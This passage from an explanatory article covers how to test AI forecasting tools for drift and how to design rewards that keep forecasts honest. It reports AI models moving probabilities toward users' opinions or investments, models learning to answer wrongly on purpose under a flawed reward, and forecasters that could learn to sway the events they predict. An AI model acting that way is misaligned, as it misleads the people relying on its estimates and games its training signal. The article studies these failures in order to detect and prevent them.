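Upward and downward drift can cancel out in a single plot, so the test uses two plots, one for questions where customers' own estimates are higher than the tool's published forecast and one for questions where they are lower. If the tool's forecasts are biased toward customers' estimates, they will be too high in the first plot and too low in the second.

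Most tools use many different percentages, so the tester has to group them, and the choice of groups can change the resulting plot. For one set of 86 rain forecasts in Niger, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* shows drastically different plots with 9, 10 and 11 groups. The paper's alternative derives the groups from the data. It sorts the forecasts from low to high, starts with each forecast as its own group, and merges neighboring groups whenever the one with lower forecasts has the higher frequency of rain. For forecasts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% with outcomes no, yes, no, yes, yes, this merges the 20% and 30% forecasts into a group with a frequency of 50%.

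To see how much of the remaining pattern is noise, a tester can simulate outcomes many times as though every forecast probability were correct, redrawing the curve each time. If the real curve goes outside the band that contains 90% of the simulated curves, the forecasts are probably miscalibrated. This test also assumes that the questions are independent.

A better forecaster can look worse on a calibration plot. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, one forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, so the second forecaster looks miscalibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

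### How many questions it takes

To test whether forecasts near p are too high or too low by an amount d, the number of independent questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drift if it exists.

| True chance | Drift to detect | Independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 190 |
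| 60% | 5 points | 750 |
| 60% | 2 points | 4,700 |
| 4% | 2 points | 750 |
| 4% | 1 point | 3,000 |

By these numbers, most customers can't detect small drifts. The numbers also hold only if someone recorded every outcome correctly. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when researchers used automated search to settle questions. If 1% of both yes and no outcomes are recorded wrongly, events with a 4% chance appear to happen 4.9% of the time. That 0.9-point error is almost as large as the one-point drift that 3,000 questions could detect, so people should check the outcomes of rare events by hand.

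Questions with correlated errors provide less information than the same number of independent questions. The formula that Begin and colleagues apply to copies of a model can be used to calculate the difference. Ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6 independent ones. A test that needs 750 independent questions would then need about 2,100 of these, in 210 groups of ten.

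### Does the tool add to the crowd?

A calibration plot can't show whether a tool knows anything that the market or its customers don't. To find out, fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on both forecasts:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the tool + c × log-odds of the crowd.

The crowd's number can be a market price, or the users' average belief if the tester asks for it before they see the forecast.

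| Weight on the tool, b | Weight on the crowd, c | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 0 | The tool already includes what the crowd knows |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | The tool adds nothing to the crowd |
| Positive | Positive | Each has information that the other lacks |
| Above 1 | Negative | The tool leans too far toward the crowd |

A negative weight on the crowd is the clearest sign of drift in this test. Suppose a publisher's estimate already includes everything the crowd knows, but the publisher moves it a fraction k of the way toward the crowd in log-odds. Undoing the move gives

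log-odds of the estimate = (log-odds of the tool − k × log-odds of the crowd)/(1 − k).

The regression should therefore give b = 1/(1 − k) and c = −k/(1 − k). At the bookmaker's most profitable price, k is one half, so b is 2 and c is −1.

If the crowd has information that the publisher left out of its estimate, c rises, which can hide the drift. Suppose the most accurate forecast would give the crowd a quarter of the weight, and the publisher moves its estimate a quarter of the way toward the crowd's. The regression then gives a weight of 1 to the published forecast and 0 to the crowd's, as it would for an honest tool.

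Calibration alone can't separate these cases, as Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, shows for Italian soccer. The model rates each team's attack and defense from past goals. On 2,660 matches, its forecasts of home wins had a calibration slope of 0.995, where 1 is ideal, compared with 1.103 for the bookmakers' closing odds. But the best combination of the two gave the model a weight of zero. The model's probabilities were honest, but they separated likely winners from unlikely ones less well than the odds did. (A copy of a well-calibrated price would also pass a calibration test.)

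Pitcan then fitted a similar model to shots on target. It had a weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, so it contained new information, but a weight of zero when combined with the odds. A vendor can therefore truthfully show that its new version contains information the old one lacked, even if neither adds anything to a market price that is available for free.

The paper also corrects Pitcan's own 2018 study, which fed bookmakers' odds into a model and then compared the model's accuracy with the bookmaker's. The same mistake is easy to make when testing an AI tool that searches the web, because the tool may find the market price and not report it.

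The two forecasts must come from the same moment. Closing odds, for example, include late team news that Pitcan's model lacked. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models' forecasts with the price on the forecasting site Manifold at each model's training cutoff. Even then, the models' average forecast had a Brier score about twice the market's.

Estimating the weights also takes many questions. On the 76 market questions that Alur and colleagues used, the 95% interval for the market's weight ran from 0 to 58%. As a rough guide, suppose p(1 − p) averages 0.2 and the tool's log-odds typically differ by 0.5 from the value predicted from the crowd's number. Detecting a weight of 0.3 on the tool then takes about 7.84/(0.3² × 0.2 × 0.5²), or 1,750 questions. If the tool nearly always repeats the price, the regression can't separate the weights, but plotting the tool's forecasts against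 the prices will show the copying.

### Change the prompt without changing the evidence

A tester can check for drift without knowing the outcome by comparing two answers to the same question. The tester asks about the bill in a fresh session with memory off, then repeats the question with one sentence added.

| Added sentence | What an estimate should do |
|---|---|
| "I think the chance is 80%." | Move little, if at all |
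| "Daniel thinks the chance is 80%." | Move as much as for the user's opinion |
| "I have bet £5,000 on it passing." | Stay almost the same |
| "I have bet £5,000 on it failing." | Stay almost the same |
| "A random number generator produced 80." | Stay the same |
| "The market price is 80 cents." | Move toward 80%, if the tool hadn't seen the price |
| "Ten government members now oppose it." | Fall |

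The named third person is borrowed from Atwell and colleagues, who found that models often shifted their estimates more for the user than for someone else. The last sentence is needed because a tool that ignores everything in the prompt would pass most of the other tests. It should contain real news, since a tool that searches the web may discover that an invented fact is false.

The random number is a control for the market price. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research in which stronger GPT models kept moving toward numbers in the prompt even when told to ignore them. If a tool's forecast moves five points when shown a random 80 and fifteen when shown a market price of 80, only about ten of those fifteen points can be a response to the market's evidence. The paper also separates three ways a prompt can suggest a number: calling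 it the status quo, filling it in as the default, or seeming to endorse it. A tester should likewise change one thing at a time.

Small changes in wording can matter too. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varies whether the user outranks the AI and whether the stakes are high, and separates the effects of correct and incorrect opinions. It also cites a finding that asking "Are you sure?" can make models reverse correct answers. This question is an easy extra test because it adds no evidence about the bill.

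*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of shift in nine AI models. Each model gave a probability with and without a statement of the user's view or investment interest, and its score is the shift divided by the largest shift possible in that direction. A move from 60% to 70% is 10 of a possible 40 points, so it scores 25%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 9%, Kimi K3 scored 20%, and the highest score was 35%. A score of 9% would move a 60% forecast to about 64%, and a score of 35% would move it to 74%.

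The score has no third-person control, so some of the movement may be a reasonable response to an opinion. Moving a forecast because the user owns an investment is harder to defend. The scores also come from general models in a chat, and a commercial forecasting product built on one of them may behave differently.

Repeated answers to the same prompt vary, so a single pair is weak evidence of drift. If answers vary by about ten percentage points, as they did for GPT-5.1, the difference between two answers has a variance of 0.02. Substituting 0.02 for p(1 − p) in the sample-size formula gives about 63 questions to detect an average shift of five points, compared with 750 for a calibration test. The test needs more questions if the shift differs between them. The tester should include opinions on both sides and measure movement toward the user's view, because upward and downward shifts would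 otherwise cancel.

### Reverse the question

The chance that the bill passes this year and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against both forecasts. If the tool gives p to the question and q to its negation, the violation is

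−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The violation is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 60% and 50%, which add up to 110%, have a violation of about 0.01, the paper's threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but their violation is 0.057 because ten points matter more near the ends of the scale. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of questions from forecasting sites and 52% of those based on news articles, though today's models may do better.

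The check catches a tool that leans toward "yes." If the tool adds five points to every answer, the two answers will total 110%. But the check misses a tool that favors one outcome. If a company tries to please supporters by raising the bill's chance of passing from 60% to 70% and lowering its chance of failing from 40% to 30%, the total is still 100%. A tool that always answers 50% also passes the check.

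Passing is also weak evidence of accuracy. Across the forecasters in the study, more violations of this rule went with worse Brier scores on questions from forecasting sites (a correlation of 0.60), but with better scores on the news questions (−0.36). Violations of a more demanding rule went with worse scores on both sets, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. Under that rule, the chance of P, times the chance of Q if P happens, must equal the chance of both. For example, the chance that the bill passes this year, times the chance that a court then blocks it, should equal the chance that it passes and a court blocks it. Even so, making one model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

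### Compare what different customers see

A company can pass all these tests on a new account and still show other customers different numbers. The illegal bookmakers Strumpf studied charged loyal Yankees fans more, and an AI product could similarly use a customer's history to adjust its forecasts.

A tester can set up several accounts that differ in one respect, such as location, past bets or past questions about one party, and ask the same neutral question twice from each account, all within a few minutes. If two answers to the same account differ as much as answers to different accounts, the tool is probably noisy. The tester can check this formally by shuffling the account labels many times and counting how often the shuffled differences are as large as the real ones.

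New test accounts may not have enough history to trigger any adjustment, so dated screenshots from real customers can help. Testers can also compare the app's forecasts with those from the version the company offers to software developers, and with those it entered in public contests. A gap between the app and a contest entry made at the same time is direct evidence that the company publishes more than one number for the same event. The company might have a harmless reason, such as using a cheaper model in the app, so testers should ask before concluding that the gap is drift.

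### How tests go wrong

Leaked answers make a tool look better than it is, and date limits on search engines don't reliably keep them out. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 prominently featured American electoral politics, which the date became associated with only in 2021. A model may also know about events after its stated training cutoff. If a live test is impossible, the test can use events that happened after the model's release.

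The timing of a backtest can reveal an answer even if nothing leaks from the web. Suppose someone in 2025 asks a model to forecast, as though from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions that would be settled by the test date whatever the answer.

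Questions written after the event are often too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. News reports mostly describe things that happened, so questions based on them can also contain clues to the answer. Simple classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset.

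Counting related questions as independent makes chance results look certain. On Polymarket, the average return on longshots was positive or negative depending on whether researchers counted contracts or events. Treating related questions as independent also rewards gambling, because if hundreds of them depend on one election, a forecaster who treats a 50–50 race as settled has an even chance of an outstanding score. A tester can resample whole events when calculating confidence intervals, and repeat the test in a period whose questions don't depend on the same election.

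Scoring forecasts against prices instead of outcomes rewards a tool for copying prices, so the tester should use prices only in the regression. Testing many topics separately can also produce false alarms, because at the 5% level about one honest tool in twenty will fail on any given topic by chance. The tester should choose the main comparison in advance and treat other findings as reasons to run a new test.

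### From the pattern to the reward

These tests measure what a tool does, but several different rewards, or a lack of skill, can produce the same pattern. If the tool has less information than the crowd, the crowd's forecast usually gets a positive weight in the regression. That weight falls if the tool's forecasts are too close to the crowd's. The table lists likely rewards to ask the vendor about.

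| Pattern | Likely reward | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts move toward the user's opinion, but less for a third person's | Approval or retention | Noise between runs; a general habit of agreeing, learned before the product existed |
| Weight above 1 on the tool and negative on the crowd | Profit from customers' leanings, or approval | The tool put too much trust in a biased price |
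| Weight near 0 on the tool and near 1 on the market | Matching market prices | Lack of skill; a price recorded later than the forecast |
| Forecasts too close to 50% | Suspense, or fear of blame | Excessive caution in the model; averaging many forecasts |
| Forecasts too close to 0% and 100% | Approval for sounding sure, or a prize for finishing first | Lack of skill; training that rewards only correct answers |
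| Small risks overstated | Avoiding complaints about surprises | Too many such events in the training data |
| A question and its negation add up to more than 100% | A bookmaker's margin | A lean toward "yes"; a badly worded negation |
| Different customers see different numbers | Retention, or profit from each customer's leanings | Noise; news between requests; different models |
| Forecasts stay midway between rival camps despite news | Balanced reactions | Lack of skill; the tool missed the news |
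| Good calibration but low resolution | None needed | Lack of skill; hard questions |

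## Set a reward that keeps the forecast honest

Once drift is found, the lasting fix is to change what the forecaster is rewarded for. A developer or buyer can do this by training on real outcomes, keeping commercial aims out of the estimate, or changing who pays.

### Train on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones. The model read headlines from before a certain date, gave a probability, and was rewarded with the negative of its Brier score. It saw the questions in date order and only once each, because a second pass would have taught it the answers. The table shows results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions.

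| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model slightly more accurate than a much larger one, but it was still far behind the market.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the logarithmic score to train a 32-billion-parameter model on only 5,120 questions. The model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179, though it had plenty of room to improve because it started out barely better than always answering 50%. A second language model decided how each event had turned out without seeing the forecasts. This is worth copying, because a judge who knows the forecast may settle doubtful cases in its favor. Both studies come largely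 from Lightning Rod Labs, which makes tools for this kind of training.

The models in those two studies used news that others had collected. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that also searched for news itself, and scored its forecasts on several dates before each event. On questions with two or more possible answers, training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. When they gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Articles found by the trained model improved the score of whichever model read them by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the gain came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

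Market prices are a less noisy target than outcomes. But in *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, the developer ivy0 switched from prices to outcomes and noted that prices bring "limits and biases."

### Check that the reward is still proper

A small change to a proper scoring rule can make it stop favoring honest forecasts. Sahoo suggests discouraging overconfidence with a penalty equal to the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring it. This penalty would encourage overconfidence instead. If the bill has a 60% chance of passing, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.40.

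The training method can also distort forecasts when the scoring rule is good. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used artificial questions with known probabilities to measure how far GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards pushes forecasts to the extremes. The calibration error was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. Both versions were on the correct side of 50% equally often, so a vendor that reports only "percent correct" wouldn't notice the problem. In a 2025 experiment by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Ye and colleagues prove that with more than two possible answers, the division can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one answer to another. A buyer should ask how the vendor scales its rewards as well as which scoring rule it uses.

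Missing answers need a penalty too. Without one, a model scores better by skipping a question than by making any honest forecast short of certainty. An honest forecast never has an expected Brier penalty above 0.25, so a penalty of 0.25 for a missing answer is enough to remove the advantage of skipping. Turtel and colleagues set the penalty at 1 during training.

### When the model picks its own answer

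Some tools answer open questions, such as who will be the next prime minister, and give a confidence level. The Brier score alone doesn't work as a reward for these tools, because a model that names somebody who can't possibly win, with 0% confidence, is perfectly calibrated and gets the best possible score.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p. The next table shows why the weight on the Brier term matters.

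| Chance of being right | Brier term only | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus double Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With a double Brier term, a model that has less than a 50% chance of being right earns more reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to do this. With the double term, a small model's accuracy on the hardest questions in one reading test fell from 21% to 10%, while a single term kept it at 20%. When the Brier term was the only reward, the model's accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

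Damani and colleagues found that the combined reward reduced accuracy very little. On a similar reading test, a model rewarded only for correct answers got 63.0% right with a calibration error of 0.37, while a model trained with the combined reward got 62.1% right with an error of 0.03. On six other tests, the calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 without it, so the benefit carried over to new subjects, but the confidence figures there were still poor.

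In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward for open questions about news events. They report that rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration, and that rewarding the Brier score alone made the model explore less on hard questions.

### Brier or logarithmic score for rare events

Both scores reward honest forecasts, but they penalize mistakes about rare events by very different amounts. The table shows the extra expected penalty for three mistakes.

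| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0201 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.0141 |

Suppose the event is a dam failure with a true risk of 1%. Under the Brier score, the penalty for forecasting 0.1% is slightly smaller than the penalty for forecasting 2%, and less than a hundredth of the penalty for the error on the 60% event. A tiny reward for reassuring customers could therefore outweigh the penalty for understating the risk. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the same understatement is about 70% of the penalty for the error on the 60% event.

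However, the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If the dam fails after a forecast of 0.1%, the penalty is 6.9, and after a forecast of 0% it is infinite. Such rare, enormous penalties can make training erratic. Mantic found the Brier score more stable, according to Thinking Machines. A common compromise treats every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, but the model then earns no reward for distinguishing a risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 2 million.

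*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules on the same model and questions, repeating the Brier and logarithmic versions three times. Their average Brier scores were almost identical, at 0.166 and 0.165, but the logarithmic version had a lower calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066. A rule that concentrated on forecasts near 50% did worst, with a calibration error of 0.095 in a single run, hardly better than the untrained model's 0.110. More than a quarter of the test events happened, so the experiment provides little evidence about 1% risks. For a tool that warns of disasters, the arithmetic in the table is a better reason to choose the logarithmic score.

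### Publish the estimate next to the quote

A company may have good reasons to publish something other than its estimate. A bookmaker needs a price that earns money, and a flood service may want to warn people about a 5% risk. One system can make the estimate and be scored only on its accuracy, while another sets the price, tone or warning. The customer sees both, for example "Our estimate is 60%. Our price is 71p."

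This works only if the second system can read the estimate but the first never receives a customer's opinions, subscription status or past complaints. Order flow is a harder case, because it may contain real information. The estimating system can use it if outcomes alone determine how much weight it gets. The company should record each estimate before the second system runs, and later score both systems' numbers.

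The separation also has to apply when someone chooses between versions of the estimating model. That person should see each version's accuracy but not its effect on sales or retention.

Keeping both numbers lets people measure the drift between them. To show that rating agencies had enlarged the safest slices of mortgage-era securities, researchers needed both the approved sizes and the agencies' own model results.

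That also gives companies a reason to resist, because a file showing that a firm believed the probability was 60% and sold a forecast of 71% would interest regulators and opposing lawyers. The direct cost can be large too. In the bookmaker model of Zhu and colleagues, the most profitable price for the bill earns an expected £4.80 per £100 of customers' wealth when customers believe the probability is 80%. The best possible profit falls to £1.10 if they see the 60% estimate and move halfway to it, and to zero if they accept it completely. A firm that trades on its own forecasts would also be giving its advantage to competitors.

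A company that sells only forecasts has less to lose, because it can still adapt its wording and advice to its customers. Its main loss will be some customers who leave because they dislike an estimate.

A less demanding compromise is to seal the estimate. The company publishes a cryptographic hash of it immediately and the number itself after the event. Auditors can then measure the drift, and competitors see the number too late to use it. Customers also see it too late, so sealing deters distortion but doesn't help anyone make a decision before the event.

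No published trial has tested this arrangement in commercial AI forecasting, so its benefits and drawbacks are inferred from the models and the records of other industries.

### Change who pays or who chooses

Charging the people who rely on a forecast, rather than the party it judges, helps only if those people want the truth. Life insurers gained from generous bond ratings even though they were the investors, and an issuer-paid agency was stricter and more accurate than an investor-paid one. Similarly, a manager who has already promised the board a new factory may pay for a forecast that supports building it. It would be better for the finance department to pay, because it has to cover the losses.

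A firm that depends on subscriptions may also earn too little to do careful research, because one subscriber can pass a forecast on to a hundred others. It may make up the lost income by pleasing the subscribers it has.

A buyer can instead tie part of the fee to accuracy. Suppose the forecaster gains £1 from a client for every 10 points it moves from its honest forecast toward the client's view, and loses £B of its bonus for each unit increase in its expected Brier score. Moving the forecast by d, measured as a probability, earns a net 10d − Bd² pounds, which is highest at d = 5/B. The forecaster therefore gains most by moving 5 points when B is 100, and half a point when B is 1,000. Raising B shrinks the drift but never eliminates it, because for a small enough move the client's payment exceeds the lost bonus.

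Large bonuses also expose the forecaster to risk. With a £1,000 bonus, the payment for an honest 60% forecast varies by £200 depending on the outcome, and a cautious forecaster may report a number closer to 50% to reduce that difference. Spreading the bonus over hundreds of unrelated questions makes the total more predictable.

Another option is to let someone other than the borrower choose who forecasts the borrower's project. A lender could take the borrower's fee and draw a forecaster by lot from an approved list, so the borrower could no longer shop for a favorable forecast. However, a plain lottery gives weak forecasters as much work as good ones, so the list's manager will want to favor those with better records. But giving all the work to the forecaster with the best record creates a contest, which distorts forecasts in a different way.

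### Contests that reward only first place

Proper scoring rules reward honesty when each forecaster's payment depends on their own score. But a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%, according to *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007).

Suppose 100 equally well-informed people enter a contest to forecast ten unrelated events, each with a 60% chance of happening. If everyone reports 60%, they tie, and a draw gives each a 1% chance of the prize. If one entrant instead reports 70% on every event, she wins outright if at least seven happen, which has a probability of 38%. Her expected Brier score is worse by only 0.01 per event. Real entrants don't all give the same forecasts, so the advantage would usually be smaller, and rivals who also exaggerate would reduce it further.

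People do play contests this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest run by the data science site Kaggle. He modeled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is half of (1 + own score − rival's score), where the score is 1 minus the squared error. Suppose you believe an event has an 80% chance and your rival reports 90%. Your expected chance of winning is 50.5% if you report 80% and 49.4% if you report 95%. In a contest where the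 best score always wins, reporting 95% instead of 80% would raise your chance from 20% to 80%.

The drawback of the lottery is that the winner depends mostly on luck. With many unrelated events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster will eventually come out ahead, but that can take a very large number of events. If every event has an 80% chance of happening, and two forecasters honestly report 80% and 90% each time, the first needs about 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. If the organizer compared total scores instead, about 170 events would be enough. A buyer with a few hundred questions may reasonably prefer to rank forecasters by total score and accept some exaggeration.

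Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, avoid the problem by paying every forecaster according to how far their score exceeds the others' average. Forecasters can't change the others' average, so they still do best by reporting honestly. (Subtracting a group's average reward during AI training is harmless for much the same reason.) The payments add up to zero, so below-average forecasters owe money unless the organizer subsidizes them. The scheme is also harder to advertise than a contest with one large prize.

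### Forecasts that change the outcome

The usual proof of honesty also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose some members of parliament like to be on the winning side, so that publishing a forecast of r gives the bill a 0.30 + 0.5r chance of passing. A forecast of 60% is then accurate, because it produces a chance of 60%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023).

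The Brier score rewards a different forecast. Publishing 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24. Publishing 100% raises the bill's chance of passing to 80% and has an expected penalty of 0.20, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also shows that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating outcomes in this way.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close as desired to a fixed point, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. The idea is to make inaccuracy expensive compared with the gain from making the event more predictable. As an illustration (not a rule from the paper), suppose the forecaster receives

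e^(20r) × (1 + 20(1 − r)) if the bill passes, and e^(20r) × (1 − 20r) if it fails.

This rule is strictly proper when forecasts have no influence. In the example, the best forecast under it is 65%, which produces a real chance of 62.5%. But the difference between the two payments is about 1,100 times as large for a forecast of 65% as for one of 30%, so a few high forecasts would decide almost the whole total. The repair is also impossible for more than two outcomes, so it can't be used to forecast who will win a three-way leadership race.

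An accurate forecast can still do harm. If a bank will survive or fail according to what people expect, a forecast of either outcome can be accurate. The publisher can't use any measure of accuracy to choose between them.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by training on events that are already over, as in the experiments by Turtel and colleagues, because nothing the model writes can change them. *FutureWorld* instead describes a training environment that uses a live stream of questions and rewards from real outcomes. If a company published such a model's forecasts and then trained it on the results, the model could learn to influence events. To prevent this, the company could withhold a random share of forecasts from everyone and train only on those, though it would have fewer forecasts to sell. The model would then learn the chance of an event when nobody has seen the forecast, which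 may differ from the chance after publication.

### When recalibrating afterwards is enough

Retraining a model is expensive, and many buyers can't do it. Recalibration converts each published number into the frequency that past outcomes suggest. It is enough if the distortion is the same for everyone, stays the same over time, and never turns two different estimates into the same number. A constant shift in log-odds meets all three conditions. Buyers need to recheck the correction whenever the vendor updates the model.

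Recalibration fails when the distortion depends on the user. Suppose a tool raises 60% forecasts to 70% for optimists and, equally often, lowers 80% forecasts to 70% for pessimists. Its 70% forecasts will look perfectly calibrated, so recalibration won't change them, even though each is off by 10 points.

Someone who knows each user's view can recover the estimate more accurately. Under the earlier approval formula with λ = 0.5, the estimate equals 1.5 times the published number minus half the user's view. If an optimist whose own view is 80% sees 67%, and a pessimist whose own view is 30% sees 50%, the formula gives an estimate of about 60% in both cases. The vendor may have the records needed for this calculation, but an outside buyer rarely knows the users' views or λ.

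Recalibration also can't restore information that the reward has removed. If a company raises every estimate between 60% and 70% to 70% to trigger a sale, a buyer can learn only the average chance of those events. The overconfident model in Bereket and Leskovec's artificial test had the same problem. It gave 99% to every kind of event with a chance above 50%, so recalibration could turn those forecasts into about 75% but couldn't separate a 55% chance from a 95% one. Ye and colleagues measured a milder distortion, which mostly harmed calibration and left the model's ability to tell events apart largely intact, so recalibration should repair much of it.

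Corrections made after the fact are also weaker on new subjects. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge how likely each finished answer was to be right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the reading test it was trained for and 0.24 on six other tests, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for the model trained with the combined reward. The second model came fairly close but required running two large models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget. A buyer can run a smaller version of this comparison by fitting a correction to one subject and checking whether it still improves the Brier score on another.
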